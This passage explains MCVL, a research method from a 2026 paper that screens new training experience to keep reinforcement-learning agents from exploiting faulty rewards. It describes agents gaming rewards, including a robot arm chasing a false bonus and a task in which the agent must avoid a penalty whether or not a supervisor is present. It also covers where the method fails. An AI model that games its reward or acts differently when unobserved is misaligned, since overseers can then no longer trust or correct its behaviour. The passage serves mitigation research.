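All these checks look at actions already taken. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method for predicting how new experience will change the policy before the agent learns from it. MCVL addresses faulty rewards rather than faulty labels. In one simulated task, a robot arm should reach a target but gets a large false bonus for holding its tip in a particular spot.

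When the agent records a step with an unexpected reward, MCVL makes two copies of the learner and trains them for a while, one with the new step and the other without it. It then runs both policies in a simulator and scores them with a learned estimator, which adds up predicted rewards and a final Q-value and stays frozen during the comparison. The agent keeps the step only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

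The long forecast is essential. In one test by Opryshko and colleagues, comparing policies before and after a single update did not reliably prevent the agent from exploiting the reward. By the time the policy's behavior had visibly changed, the critic had already learned to assign value to the false bonus.

Across four grid-based tasks and three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faulty reward. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The estimator also had to be pretrained on data free of the exploit. Without any pretraining, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner.

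Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimator's estimate of every relevant policy's return is within ε of the truth, accepting a step can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε. This guarantee is loose, since with ε = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for success, a step that lowers the success rate from 60 to 41 percent could still pass. The bound also applies to each decision separately, so small losses can add up. In practice, some of the estimator's errors cancel because it scores both policies.

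MCVL can still miss dangerous errors, because it admits data that encourages the wrong behavior if the estimator already gives that behavior a high value. In another task, the agent should avoid a penalty cell whether or not a supervisor is present. When the experimenters raised the number of supervisors from one to ten, which changed only what the agent saw, the predicted rewards became inaccurate and MCVL caught harmful steps less consistently.

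A forecast like the one in MCVL could screen a batch of preference labels before training, though Opryshko and colleagues did not test MCVL on such labels. On a real robot, the forecast would require a simulator or a learned model of the task, and an estimator to score the results whose errors differ from the critic's. If the critic that overrates hard squeezes also scores the forecasts, labels that train the arm to squeeze harder will pass the screen.
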